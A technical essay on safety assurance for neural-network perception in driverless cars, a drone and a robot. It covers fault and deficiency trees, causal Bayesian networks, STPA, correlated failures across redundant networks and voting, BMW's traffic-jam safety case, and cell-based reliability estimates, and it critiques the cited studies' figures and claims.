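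This seems a practical way to organise what engineers already know about a network's weaknesses, but it does not quantify them. Zeller says that no approach was yet available for assigning probabilities to deficiencies, and suggests Bayesian networks as a possibility.

Combining the condition and the weakness into a single event can also hide a shared cause. If dusk affects two sensors, it appears inside two separate deficiencies, and the tree does not show that they tend to occur together. The fuse in the braking example caused the same kind of problem, but the analyst could write the fuse as one event, F, that fed both channels. Zeller accepts that modelling the condition and the weakness separately is sometimes better.

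### Conditions that come together

Weather, traffic and light depend on each other much more than the parts of a well-designed machine do. In the earlier example, 1 demand in 1,000 involved a dark coat at dusk. Suppose an analyst knows only that 1 demand in 50 comes at dusk and that 1 pedestrian in 50 wears a dark coat. Multiplying these gives 1 in 2,500, which is too low by a factor of 2.5, because people are more likely to wear dark coats and to walk home at dusk in winter. Kramer and colleagues include a check for common causes, which might catch this error. But multiplying separate exposures gives a safe upper bound only if the conditions do not tend to occur together.

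The other difficulty is that logic gates have only true or false inputs and outputs. A partly hidden pedestrian is harder to detect, but the network often succeeds, and it sometimes misses a pedestrian in plain view.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) compares a fault tree with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram that allows for both. Despite its name, it is not a neural network. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and each item has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Experts draw the arrows, and the probabilities come from data.

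The example is a car with two sensors, each with its own detection software. The first sensor does worse with small or occluded objects, and the second does worse with dense traffic and distant objects. A fusion step combines their outputs and almost always finds an object if either sensor does. The figures do not come from a real system.

In the fault tree, the probability that an object is largely occluded is fixed at 10 percent. In the Bayesian network, this probability also averages 10 percent, but it ranges from 1 percent for large objects in light traffic to 27 percent for small objects in dense traffic. Gansch and colleagues calculate two standard measures for each condition. Birnbaum importance is how much the probability of a miss rises when the condition is present instead of absent, here in units of 1 in 10,000. Risk reduction worth is the factor by which the probability of a miss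 falls if the condition never occurs.

| Condition | Importance, tree | Importance, Bayesian network | Risk reduction, tree | Risk reduction, Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small object | 3.78 | 3.12 | 2.8 | 1.50 |
| Largely occluded | 3.36 | 4.39 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| Dense traffic | 2.94 | 3.35 | infinite | 3.59 |
| Distant object | 3.92 | 3.52 | infinite | 2.31 |

Occlusion moves from third place to first. Dense traffic hides objects from the first sensor and also makes the second less reliable, so the backup tends to be weak where objects are occluded.

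The infinite values come from the tree's strict gates, which let the second sensor err only if traffic is dense and the object is distant. A designer relying on the tree could therefore expect no misses at all if the car stayed out of dense traffic. In the Bayesian network, the second sensor still misses about 0.3 percent of objects in light traffic, so avoiding dense traffic reduces misses by a factor of 3.59. The published figures also imply different overall miss rates, about 1.2 in 10,000 for the tree and 1.9 in 10,000 for the Bayesian network.

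The figure of 4.39 includes both the effect of occlusion and the effect of the dense traffic that comes with it. Gansch and colleagues also calculate the effect of changing occlusion while leaving traffic and object size alone, and their results imply a rise of only about 2.2 in 10,000. An engineer needs the 4.39 to find where the car is most at risk, and the 2.2 to decide whether to mount the camera higher so that it sees over parked cars. The tree's 3.36 is wrong for both purposes.

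### Choosing a fix

The same paper gives a separate example of how confusing the two kinds of number can make a car worse. A camera misses 5.5 percent of objects overall. The engineers can add a step that changes the brightness of each image before the network processes it, and they use past results to decide whether to brighten or darken the images. The miss rates below are derived from the paper's probabilities.

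| Brightness | Misses among images that happen to be this bright | Misses if every image were this bright |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

Judging by the middle column, the engineers should brighten the images. But bright images mostly come from sunny days, when the network does well for other reasons. The weather is sunny 60 percent of the time, rainy 30 percent and snowy 10 percent, while among bright images the shares are 82.5, 15 and 2.5 percent. With bright images, the network misses 4 percent of objects in sun, 8 percent in rain and 10.5 percent in snow. The two ways of averaging give

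0.825 × 4% + 0.15 × 8% + 0.025 × 10.5% = 4.76%

0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 5.85%.

The second line keeps the weather as it is, which is right for this decision because brightening an image does not make the day sunnier. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the first line is P(miss | high) and the second is P(miss | do(high)).

Gansch and colleagues compare two designs. One shifts images towards high brightness, in line with the correlation, and raises missed detections from 5.5 to 5.66 percent. The other shifts some of the dark images and 40 percent of the bright ones to medium brightness, and lowers missed detections to 5.39 percent. These differences are small, and the probabilities are again illustrative. The calculation also assumes that the network handles an image darkened by software as well as one taken in medium light, which engineers would have to test.

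Real projects can run into the same problem. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, studied a car that parks itself. They used a fault tree for a collision with a pedestrian to find the conditions that matter, such as fog, lighting, speed and road surface. A Bayesian network uses these conditions to estimate, while the car is moving, how far to trust the object detector. They also showed how to refine the limits of safe operation by fitting a decision tree to simulated drives. For a certain range of fog and sun angle, one of the resulting rules puts the car inside its limits when vehicle lighting is at most about 60 lux and outside them when it is brighter. Strong light may reflect off the fog and dazzle the camera, or the brighter drives in the simulation may have been harder for some unrelated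 reason, but nobody can tell which from the rule alone.

The drawback of a Bayesian network is that someone has to fill in its tables. The tree needs one set of probabilities for occlusion, while the Bayesian network needs nine, one for each combination of three object sizes and three levels of traffic. With five such causes, it would need 243. Many of those combinations would be rare, and a test might contain no examples of them. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024) sort the conditions in a scenario by their role in the causal chain so that engineers can refine the model gradually, which should help to keep the early versions small.

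Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, who worked with Burton on extending the conventional methods, have since joined others in proposing a more ambitious kind of model. Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, complains that a project's simulations, run-time monitors and safety case may each define the system's limits differently. A model that predicts well does not solve this. It may have learned only that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers need to know how safety changes when visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades.

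*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes one shared model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The model covers the surroundings, the context and the state of the system, and combines strict rules, probabilities and causal links in a form that a computer can check. Engineers could use it to analyse hazards, derive requirements and monitor the system in use. Zou and colleagues illustrate it with driving examples. A shared model would remove the inconsistencies between documents, but an error in a causal link would affect everything built on the model, from the requirements to the monitor.

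### Starting from the commands

Nancy Leveson, who helped develop fault trees for software in the 1980s, later moved away from failures as the starting point. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) summarises her later view that accidents are a problem of control rather than failure, and that a system's safety cannot be worked out from the reliability of its components alone. Leveson built system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on this idea. STPA treats a system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback.

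The braking example goes through STPA as follows.

The analyst first names the losses to prevent, here death or injury, and the system states that could lead to them. Graubohm and colleagues chose the state "the car is closer to a pedestrian than an adequate minimum distance".

The next step is to draw a diagram of what controls what. The brake controller sends commands to the brakes, which slow the car. The camera and radar send data back to the controller, which acts on its estimate of road conditions, and that estimate can be wrong.

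The analyst then takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists four ways, and they apply to braking like this:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when the car needs it | The controller does not order braking for a pedestrian in the car's path |
| Given in the wrong context | The controller orders hard braking for a shadow, with another car close behind |
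| Too early or too late | The controller orders braking when the car can no longer stop in time |
| Too long or too short | The controller releases the brakes before the pedestrian has left the path |

The braking fault tree covered missing and late braking, but braking for a shadow needed a separate tree. In STPA, all three cases come from the same list.

For each unsafe command, the analyst looks for scenarios that could produce it. For example, the detector in a pipeline may be allowed to miss a pedestrian for three images in a row, while the planner drops anyone missing for two. The controller then releases the brakes, although every component has met its specification. An ordinary fault tree could include this case, but an analyst who looks only for failed parts would probably not think of it.

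The last step turns the scenarios into constraints, such as "the controller must not release the brakes until it has confirmed that the path is clear". The wording of these constraints matters. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) requires an emergency braking system to brake when an object is approaching and the system detects an imminent collision. If the network misses a pedestrian, the constraint is satisfied even though the car drives on. The paper treats detection as a separate action with its own requirements, but writing them still involves the old problem of defining what a pedestrian is.

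### What STPA has found in systems that learn

Graubohm and colleagues used STPA to look for triggering conditions that could make a driverless car come too close to a pedestrian. They considered two kinds of dangerous behaviour, failing to stop and swerving out of the lane, and found 14 unsafe commands that could lead to them. They consider the method usable for this purpose, but say that, like fault tree analysis, it aims to find causes of hazards the analyst has already identified. They also disagree with the example in ISO 21448, which lists causal factors without writing out full scenarios. They think this may seriously limit the triggering conditions an analyst can find, because it leads only to weaknesses that are already known.

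Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 studies that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. In all of them the smallest unit was a whole component, so the network was one box in the diagram. Only two covered the development of the system as well as its operation. Qi and colleagues regard this as a gap because a network's errors may come from its data or training. Their own version, DeepSTPA, adds the people and steps involved in collecting data and training the network. This is an improvement because an analyst can say what it would mean for a person to label images late or wrongly.

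DeepSTPA also divides the network into its layers, with functions such as "extract features". This is less convincing, because every convolutional layer extracts features and nobody has specified which ones, so the analyst still cannot tell when a layer is working badly. Qi and colleagues compared their method with ordinary STPA on an emergency braking system that had learned by trial and error. They mainly compared how much of the system each diagram covers, reasoning that including more control actions in the diagram may help the analyst find more unsafe ones.

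In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. A single network, also trained by trial and error, turns sensor readings directly into movements. The drone has no separate controller for avoiding trees, so they could not draw the usual diagram. Instead, they divided the mission into flying to the area, avoiding obstacles and landing, and tested the network on each phase. For obstacle avoidance, they listed four unsafe actions, such as swerving too late or not hard enough, then flew the drone past a tree in different winds.

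| Wind | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None, or 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The recorded flights suggested that the problem arose because the drone steered with too little or too much force in the stronger wind. Training had included too little wind, so the researchers added more in stages, but they leave the results for a later paper. Dividing the mission worked because anyone can see when a drone is avoiding a tree without knowing what the network is doing inside.

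The evidence does not support the researchers' conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its original training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. At that wind speed, 1 flight in 20 failed. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which is the first hazard on the researchers' list. They also tested the still-air case with only 20 flights, and by the rule of three, 20 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 15 percent. The researchers used STPA to decide what to look for, but their claim that the drone is safe depends on the flight results.

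A hospital project illustrates Leveson's argument. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot being developed to hold patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot do this themselves because of the radiation. The researchers used STPA to analyse how patients and staff interact with the robot, and another method to analyse technical faults. They found that many hazards came from actions at the wrong moment or from people misreading what the robot was doing, rather than from failed components. Perfect posture tracking would not have removed these hazards, but the result does not show how common they are compared with errors in perception, because a project that applies STPA to human interaction will naturally find hazards there.

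### The condition nobody listed

All these methods begin with a list that people write. Kramer and colleagues consider it impossible to describe every relevant driving scenario explicitly, and their upper bound holds only if the listed cases cover the whole scenario. The list also depends on who writes it. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) asked ChatGPT for unsafe actions of an emergency braking module, and safety experts then wrote their own list after considering the answer. The experts' list includes braking so often that the brakes wear out, which other analysts might reasonably treat as a cost issue and leave out.

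*AV-SLAF* (Lyu, Kou and colleagues, 2025) combines STPA with cause trees to analyse driverless vehicles in a port. It identifies 84 pairs, each made up of a performance limitation and a triggering condition. These pairs are useful to test, but the count doesn't show how many others are missing.

A condition missing from a fault tree adds nothing to its total. The network in the earlier example missed about 9 pedestrians in 10,000, and 7 of the 9 wore dark coats at dusk. If the engineers had listed every condition except that one, their tree would have given about 2 in 10,000, and nothing in the tree would have revealed the error. Measuring M directly includes these misses even if nobody thought of dark coats, as long as enough of them appear in the test. A measured miss rate far above the tree's total is therefore a sign that the list is incomplete.

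In *Combining functional safety and SOTIF Analysis using Component Fault and Deficiency Trees*, Zeller makes the stronger claim that these trees make it possible to show that all risks have been sufficiently mitigated. That can be true only of the risks in the tree. Zeller makes the same claim in the rover study, but also says, more modestly, that the method supports the effort to keep the number of unknown failures small.

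A Bayesian network can fail in a worse way, because leaving out a condition may reverse the action it supports. If nobody had thought of the weather in the brightness example, the diagram would have had a single arrow, from brightness to misses, and the causal calculation would have given the same answer as the correlation. The engineers would have relied on that result to brighten the images, which would have raised the miss rate to 5.66 percent.

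STPA depends on a list too. Graubohm and colleagues stress that the hazards must come from outside STPA, and criticise several publications for suggesting that STPA can find them. If the analyst forgets a kind of dangerous behaviour, the analysis will not link any unsafe command to it or produce a scenario for it. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that their version of STPA cannot guarantee finding every scenario that leads to a loss.

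STPA examines control actions, which are easier to list completely than causes of failure. A car can only brake, accelerate, steer and signal, so an analyst can check each command for the four ways it can be unsafe and be fairly sure of missing none. By contrast, the list of things that might confuse a camera has no end. A constraint on a command can work even if the list of causes is incomplete. For example, the mammography robot may move only when the system has verified the patient's posture, the equipment is ready and the radiographer has approved, which blocks a premature movement whatever its cause.

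For the car, a similar constraint would be to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it has confirmed to be clear. Engineers can write this constraint without having thought of dark coats. But the car needs some way to confirm that the road is clear, and if it relies on the camera network, it can't distinguish a pedestrian the network misses from an empty road. The constraint then protects the pedestrian only if another sensor detects them.

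## Whether separate networks fail independently

A second sensor is useful only when the first one misses a pedestrian, so its value depends on how often both miss the same person. The braking example is based on the assumption that a camera miss does not make a radar miss more likely. Most of what engineers gain by testing parts separately also depends on this assumption, but measurements suggest that it is usually false for neural networks doing the same job.

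### What independence is worth

Suppose a car has a camera channel, a radar channel and a lidar (laser scanner) channel, and brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. With this two-out-of-three vote, a single channel can neither prevent braking by missing someone nor cause braking by a false alarm. Let each channel miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, any given pair of channels misses the same pedestrian once in a million demands. There are three pairs, so the vote fails with probability

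3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 in a million.

The second term corrects for the very rare demands on which all three channels miss, which the first term counts three times.

By the rule of three, each channel needs about 3,000 demands without a miss, while testing the vote itself would take about a million. Engineers can test all three channels on the same 3,000 demands, so multiplying the channels' miss rates cuts testing by more than 99 percent.

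Now suppose that in the original car, with only a camera and a radar, 5 percent of each channel's misses are shared. Over a million demands, each channel misses 1,000 pedestrians, and 50 of these are the same people. The other 950 misses in each channel are independent, and they coincide by chance about 0.9 times. The brakes and the controller add one failure each:

50 + 0.9 + 2 ≈ 53 in a million.

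That is nearly 18 times the original 3 in a million. Reliability engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model, where beta is the shared fraction.

| Shared fraction of each channel's misses | Both channels miss, per million | Car does not brake, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 4 |
| 1% | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 51 | 53 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,002 |

If two channels share only 0.1 percent of their failures, the failure probability calculated at the AND gate doubles. A third channel does not help if it shares the same failures. If all three share 5 percent of their failures, failures of the two-out-of-three vote also rise from about 3 in a million to about 53 in a million.

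Engineers could try to measure the shared fraction by checking how often the radar also misses the pedestrians that the camera misses. If the channels are independent, the radar misses 1 in 1,000 of them. To support that figure, the engineers would need about 3,000 camera misses, all caught by the radar. At one camera miss per 1,000 demands, that takes 3 million demands, three times as many as they would need to test the whole car. Showing that the radar misses at most 5 percent of those pedestrians takes only about 60 camera misses, or 60,000 demands, but as the table shows, 5 percent is not nearly good enough. The engineers can speed up the measurement by testing in conditions where the camera does badly, provided they know what those conditions are.

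### Why networks miss the same pedestrians

Two networks can share failures without sharing a defect, simply because some inputs are hard for both. In the earlier example, 1 demand in 1,000 involved a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. The network missed 70 percent of those pedestrians and 1 in 5,000 of all others, or about 9 in 10,000 overall. Suppose a second team builds another network with the same miss rates, and that within each kind of demand the two networks' misses are independent. Both miss the pedestrian with probability

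1/1,000 × 0.7² + 999/1,000 × (1/5,000)² ≈ 4.9 in 10,000.

Multiplying the networks' overall miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 8 in 10 million, which is about 600 times too low. More than half of each network's misses are shared, although the teams never spoke to each other.

In general, if θ₁ and θ₂ are the two networks' miss rates on each kind of demand, then

P(both miss) = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

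The covariance is positive when the networks tend to have trouble with the same demands. It is zero if the second channel is a radar that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 regardless of clothing, so multiplying the overall rates is correct in that case. A negative covariance would be even better, since each channel would then be strongest where the other is weak.

Some pedestrians seem to be hard for every network to detect. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares several pedestrian detectors and finds that they perform worst when something hides a person's lower body, such as a parked car. All of them also miss people significantly more often when their legs are close together, which the paper notes is often the case for people standing still at crossings.

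Training can add to the overlap. Teams often use the same public image collections, and if the people who labelled the images overlooked pedestrians in poor light, every network trained on those labels learns to overlook them too. Teams also tend to choose similar network designs, and separate networks may run on the same equipment. *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies* (Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén) suggests using diverse parallel networks in aircraft to avoid missing objects, but warns that putting more functions on one chip can make common causes harder to analyse. Shared software has a similar effect. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), three detectors of AI-generated images all gave no answer on the same two malformed images because all three prepared images with the same code, a common cause like the fuse that fed both sensor channels.

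### How much networks share

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how much errors overlap among networks that detect objects in a driving simulator. An N-version system runs several versions of a component and combines their answers. They counted missed objects, false detections and wrong labels as errors, and reported how often all the networks in a group were wrong about an object and how often at least one was.

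These two figures are enough to test for independence. If two networks are wrong at rates a and b, then a + b equals the rate at which at least one is wrong plus the rate at which both are. For a given sum, the product a·b is largest when a and b are equal, so if the networks failed independently, both would be wrong at a rate of at most ((a + b)/2)².

| Pair of networks | Both wrong | Most that independence allows |
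|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n (similar designs) | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD (different designs) | 7.1% | 3.9% |

Using different designs clearly helps, but even the last pair shares almost twice as many errors as two independent networks would. With five different networks, all five were still wrong on 4.4 percent of objects. Each was wrong about a fifth of the time, so five independent networks would all have been wrong on about 3 objects in 10,000. When a single network used five cameras mounted up to 60 cm to either side of the centre, it was wrong on all five views for 9.7 percent of objects. These percentages do not carry over to a real car, because the networks make far more errors than a safety-critical channel could be allowed to make and the images come from one simulated town.

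Training networks separately may not stop their errors from overlapping. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…?*, found correlated errors in at least some cases even when the networks had separate data, designs and training. The correlation also persisted when they trained the networks specifically to make independent errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer, and also between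 more accurate models. The second finding suggests that better networks may not solve the problem, because as networks improve, their remaining errors may increasingly be on inputs that are hard for all of them.

Networks that use different types of sensor should fail more independently, because darkness affects a camera but not a radar. The evidence partly supports this. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) reports that distance matters more for camera-based pedestrian detectors, while the pedestrian's speed matters more for lidar-based ones. But both kinds do worse when something partly hides the pedestrian, since neither sensor can see through a parked car. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds two causes of error unrelated to the scene. If the car's record of a sensor's position is wrong, the car misplaces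 that sensor's detections even though the sensor seems to be working. Software can also freeze or delay the data before the car combines it with data from other sensors.

An easy way to look for errors is to compare the sensors with each other. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses where camera and lidar detectors disagree, object by object. This helps find each sensor's weaknesses, but it cannot reveal a pedestrian that both sensors miss. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested a similar comparison on simple classifiers that use a language model's internal signals to predict whether a claim is true. Disagreement between the classifiers for two models revealed only about 40 percent of the errors made by the more accurate classifier.

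The braking tree requires the shared fraction for a camera and a radar that each miss about 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and none of these studies measures it.

### Voting without independence

Redundancy can still help when failures are correlated. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes three networks that mark the track ahead of a train. They have different designs but learned from the same images and receive the same camera picture. In one version of the system, a pixel counts as track if at least two networks mark it. This vote matched the true track better than the best single network did on 32 percent of the 2,328 test images, and better than the middle one did on almost 85 percent.

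Another version used the answer of the most confident network. On one tunnel image, the chosen network was completely confident but found no track, while the other two each found part of it. To catch such errors, the system lowers its overall confidence when the networks disagree, so that the train can slow down. This does not catch shared mistakes, because networks that make the same mistake agree. The study does not report how often the three networks failed together, and most of its test images were simple.

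Ordinary programs written independently can fail together far more often than chance would predict. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this in 1986, when they had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran 48 programs, written in three programming languages, on a million random inputs. If the failures were independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. Many programs had the same geometrical mistake. The task called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

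Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three programs with a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. They reasonably conclude that voting is useful. But independence predicts 115 coincidences across 1,128 pairs of programs, or about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs, so independent programs would have averaged about 0.3 failures per group. An analyst who assumed independence would have been right that voting helps, but would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 400. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) likewise say in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* that diversity can make a system more dependable without making its dependability any easier to assess.

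### BMW's traffic-jam system

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW made the safety case for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and allows the driver to look away from the road. The paper's examples use illustrative numbers and a simplified design with a two-out-of-three vote between camera, radar and lidar channels, each with its own neural network.

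In one example, the three channels face the same 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Werling and colleagues estimate each miss rate as (misses + 1)/(demands + 2), which is the average that results from treating every possible rate as equally likely before the test. The estimates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, and if the channels are independent, the vote fails with probability

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000.

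They would need about 100,000 demands without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing only the output of the vote. They conclude that the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

The reduction in testing grows as the target gets stricter. In another of their examples, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane, and they allow 1 failure in 2 million encounters. Testing the whole system would take about 2 million clean trials. Three equally good, independent channels could each miss about 4 in 10,000 and still meet the limit. Supporting that miss rate takes about 2,450 clean trials, roughly 800 times fewer. But if the channels shared 5 percent of their misses, the vote would fail about 21 times in a million, about 40 times the limit.

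Werling and colleagues call the three sensor channels "(mostly) independent" and support this by training them on separate data and checking the training software for errors that could affect all three. They also point out that radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background, so they analyse each dangerous scenario separately and measure how the sensors perform in it. This removes the scenario as a hidden common cause, just as fixing the kind of demand made the two networks in the dark-coat example independent.

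For each scenario, Werling and colleagues build a Bayesian network. In the stopped-vehicle example, the car's speed and the other vehicle's position and angle affect the distance at which each of the three channels detects it. Those distances determine when the car brakes, whether and how fast it hits the other vehicle, and how likely an injury is. Werling and colleagues find fault trees useful early in development but too limited for this step, partly because a fault tree would have to count a slightly late detection as a complete miss.

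They simulated 100,000 encounters, and the estimated rate of injury was about ten times what they could accept for all scenarios together, mainly because at higher speeds all three channels detected the vehicle later and the car needed more room to stop. So they limited how much faster the car may go than the traffic in the next lane. Multiplying the three channels' separate failure rates would not have revealed this shared cause.

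The framework is less convincing on complete misses. It treats them as independent unless engineers have identified a common cause, in which case they split the data by condition and estimate a miss rate for each. Werling and colleagues mention the beta-factor model as an alternative, but say that the fraction of failures with a shared cause is hard to estimate because failures are rare. So the factor of 100 holds only if the engineers have not overlooked an important shared cause. BMW monitors its customers' cars for unexpected behaviour, which may reveal such a cause after the system is on the road.

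### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to assess the reliability of a two-channel system without assuming that the channels fail independently. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state on its own. Channel A is complex and has a failure probability p_A. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails. Nobody can be certain of this, so B has a probability q_B of being imperfect.

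The pair can fail only if A fails on a demand and B is imperfect. B's perfection or imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and does not change from one demand to the next, so a demand that is hard for A cannot make B any more likely to be imperfect. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × q_B.

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The bound holds even if an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

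Some dependence remains in what the assessor believes about the two channels, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, acknowledge. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. If they did, p_A is 1 in 100 and q_B is 1 in 10, and otherwise both are zero. The averages are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, as before, and their product is 1 in 100,000. But the correct average of the bound is

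1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000,

which is ten times higher.

The argument does not help with a pair of neural networks, because engineers expect any network that detects pedestrians to miss some of them. That makes q_B equal to 1, so the bound is just p_A. A low q_B requires a channel with a complete specification and a design small enough for engineers to verify against it.

Such channels exist for some hazards. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system with a limiter that caps how hard the car can steer, which prevents violent swerves without perceiving anything. A driver with their hands on the wheel can correct the milder errors. Werling and colleagues also assume that the part of BMW's simplified design that counts the three channels' votes works as specified, because it is simple.

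A simple channel that can take over when a network misses a pedestrian is much harder to find. One candidate is a rule that brakes whenever the radar or lidar registers anything within stopping distance. The rule takes a few lines of code, but the channel is perfect only if the sensor also registers every pedestrian, and the car would brake for drain covers and drifting plastic bags. Engineers could add a filter to ignore harmless objects, but it would have to distinguish them from pedestrians, and a channel that does this is no longer simple enough to verify.

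## How structural reasoning and test results can be joined

In a fault tree, tests supply the probabilities and the gates combine them. When a whole neural network is treated as one basic event, all the information about it has to come from tests. Several research groups have tried to add some reasoning about the network, so that engineers need fewer tests or can learn more from them. Each method combines steps that follow by logic or arithmetic, steps that rest on measurement, and assumptions.

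### Splitting the operating domain into cells

Engineers can divide the operating domain into cells, such as day, dry night and rainy night, and test the network separately in each. They can then calculate the overall miss rate by multiplying each cell's miss rate by its share of all demands and adding the results, which is the same kind of sum as Levy and Perl's.

| Cell | Share of demands | Miss rate | Contribution |
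|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.90 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 in 10,000 |
| Dry night | 0.09 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 in 10,000 |
| Rainy night | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| All conditions | 1 | | 2.8 in 10,000 |

Rainy nights make up 1 percent of these illustrative demands and more than a third of the misses. In a wetter city, rainy nights might make up 5 percent of demands and daytime 86 percent. The total miss rate would then rise to about 6.8 in 10,000, which the engineers can calculate without retesting.

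The sum is a deduction, and it is exact as long as every demand belongs to one and only one cell. The miss rates come from tests, and the shares come from weather and traffic records. Using these miss rates assumes that the test demands in each cell resemble the ones the car will meet there. If the testers went out only in drizzle, the miss rate for rainy nights is weak evidence of the miss rate in a downpour.

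Cells also change how much testing the engineers need. By the rule of three, they need 30,000 clean demands to support the daytime rate, 3,000 for dry nights and 300 for rainy nights. A single random sample of about 10,700 clean demands would support the same total of 2.8 in 10,000. But only about 107 would fall on rainy nights, which is enough to show only that the network misses less than about 3 percent of pedestrians in those conditions.

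Smaller cells make the assumption easier to believe, but their number grows quickly. Ten conditions with three levels each give 59,049 cells, most of which no test car will ever visit. (A causal Bayesian network needs fewer figures if many of the conditions do not affect each other.)

### Cells the size of a single image

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, make the cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct label. They rely on the observation that, in image collections, pictures of different kinds of object always differ by some minimum amount, measured pixel by pixel. If a cell is smaller than that, the label of one picture is correct for every picture in the cell. A computer can then generate thousands of slightly altered pictures and check the network's answers without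 anyone labelling them.

The method estimates how often inputs fall in each cell and samples the cell to find the network's error rate there. It then multiplies the two figures for each cell and adds up the products, as before. Dong and colleagues first tried it on a puzzle set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to classify points in a square. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and gave each cell the label of the labelled points in it. If those labels conflicted, they cautiously counted the network as wrong throughout the cell. They gave each empty cell the label that the network gives most often there.

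The rule for empty cells is a serious weakness. Where the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote turns its wrong answer into the correct one, and the cell's measured error rate is zero. Dong and colleagues admit that the assumption is strong if there are regions where the network does really badly, and suggest paying people to label more points. Their own results suggest that the problem is real:

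| Points to classify | Error on ordinary test points | Error estimated from cells |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens puzzle | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Artificial set, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Artificial set, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

Since the method assumes that the data represent actual use, the ordinary test error should already be a fair estimate. The estimate from cells is lower every time, by a factor of nearly ten where data are sparse and 1.5 where they are dense. Dong and colleagues take the lower figures as a sign that the networks are robust, but undetected errors in empty cells would produce the same pattern. The published upper bound for the Siemens puzzle is also suspiciously close to the estimate. The paper's formula and printed variance would give a bound near 0.9 percent.

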